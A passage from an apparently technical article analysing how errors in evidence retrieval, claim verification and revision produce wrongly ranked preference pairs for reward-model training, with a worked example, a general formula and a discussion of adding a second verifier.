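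Search results often contain both current and outdated information. In the same study, the extracts included the current club for 34 of 47 athletes and the former club for 33, so at least 20 athletes had both. A verifier with only three labels cannot report a conflict between sources. If it reads one passage per question, as RARR's does, the verdict depends on which passage the search ranks first. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues' model got all six claims with that label wrong in the first round, though six is too few to establish a rate.

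A document can also be wrong from the start. If the encyclopedia misprinted Karen Lindholt's birth year as 1881 instead of 1871, even a perfect verifier and reviser will change a correct answer to a false one. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the date of each passage and discarding pairs when passages disagree, though comparing passages helps only if they have different origins.

### How errors become wrongly ranked pairs

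An invented calculation shows how these errors combine. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 claims, of which 7,000 are true, and each pair differs in just one claim. The other assumptions are:

- The search finds a passage that settles the claim 80% of the time. Otherwise the verifier says "not mentioned" and the system leaves the claim alone.
- One passage in 20 is wrong or outdated and disagrees with the claim.
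- If passage and claim disagree, the verifier reports a contradiction 80% of the time. If they agree, it wrongly reports one 5% of the time.
- After a correct report, the reviser copies the passage. After a false alarm, it makes a true claim false.

The search finds passages for 5,600 true claims and 2,400 false ones.

| What happens | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim becomes true | 2,400 × 0.95 × 0.80 | 1,824 |
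| A misread passage makes a true claim false | 5,600 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 266 |
| A wrong passage makes a true claim false | 5,600 × 0.05 × 0.80 | 224 |
| One false claim replaces another | 2,400 × 0.05 × 0.80 | 96 |

Of the 2,410 pairs, 490 rank a false claim above a true one, which is 20%. In general, if t is the share of claims that are true, w the share of passages that are wrong, a the false-alarm rate and m the share of disagreements that the verifier reports, the wrongly ranked share is

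$$\frac{t\,[(1-w)\,a + w\,m]}{t\,[(1-w)\,a + w\,m] + (1-t)\,m}$$

The formula does not include the share of claims for which the search finds a passage, so under these assumptions missing evidence reduces the number of pairs but not their quality. But if the system deleted claims that the evidence does not mention, it would remove 1,400 true claims and 600 false ones, and the chosen text would be the worse one in 43% of all pairs. Most of those pairs would teach the policy to leave out true information rather than to state something false.

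The share of pairs ranked wrongly depends heavily on the policy's own accuracy. If 90% of its claims are true, the same search, verifier and reviser rank 50% of pairs wrongly, because there are fewer errors to correct and more true claims to damage. A procedure that helps a weak model could therefore harm a strong one, much as correcting every claim lowered the score of RAC's more accurate biographies.

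If one pair in five is wrong and the reward model cannot distinguish the wrong pairs from the right ones, its loss is lowest when it gives the true claim a 0.8 probability of winning, which means a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.4. If half the pairs are wrong, the best difference is zero and the model learns nothing about truth from them.

The assumed verifier is more accurate than FENCE, which misjudged about one statement in four on its test. But real pairs usually contain several changes, and a revision with four good edits and one bad one is still more accurate overall than the original.

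A second verifier checking claims against the same passages would cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 20% to 11% if its errors were independent of the first verifier's and the system changed a claim only when both found a contradiction. Nearly all the remaining errors would come from wrong or outdated passages, which a second verifier cannot detect without another source.
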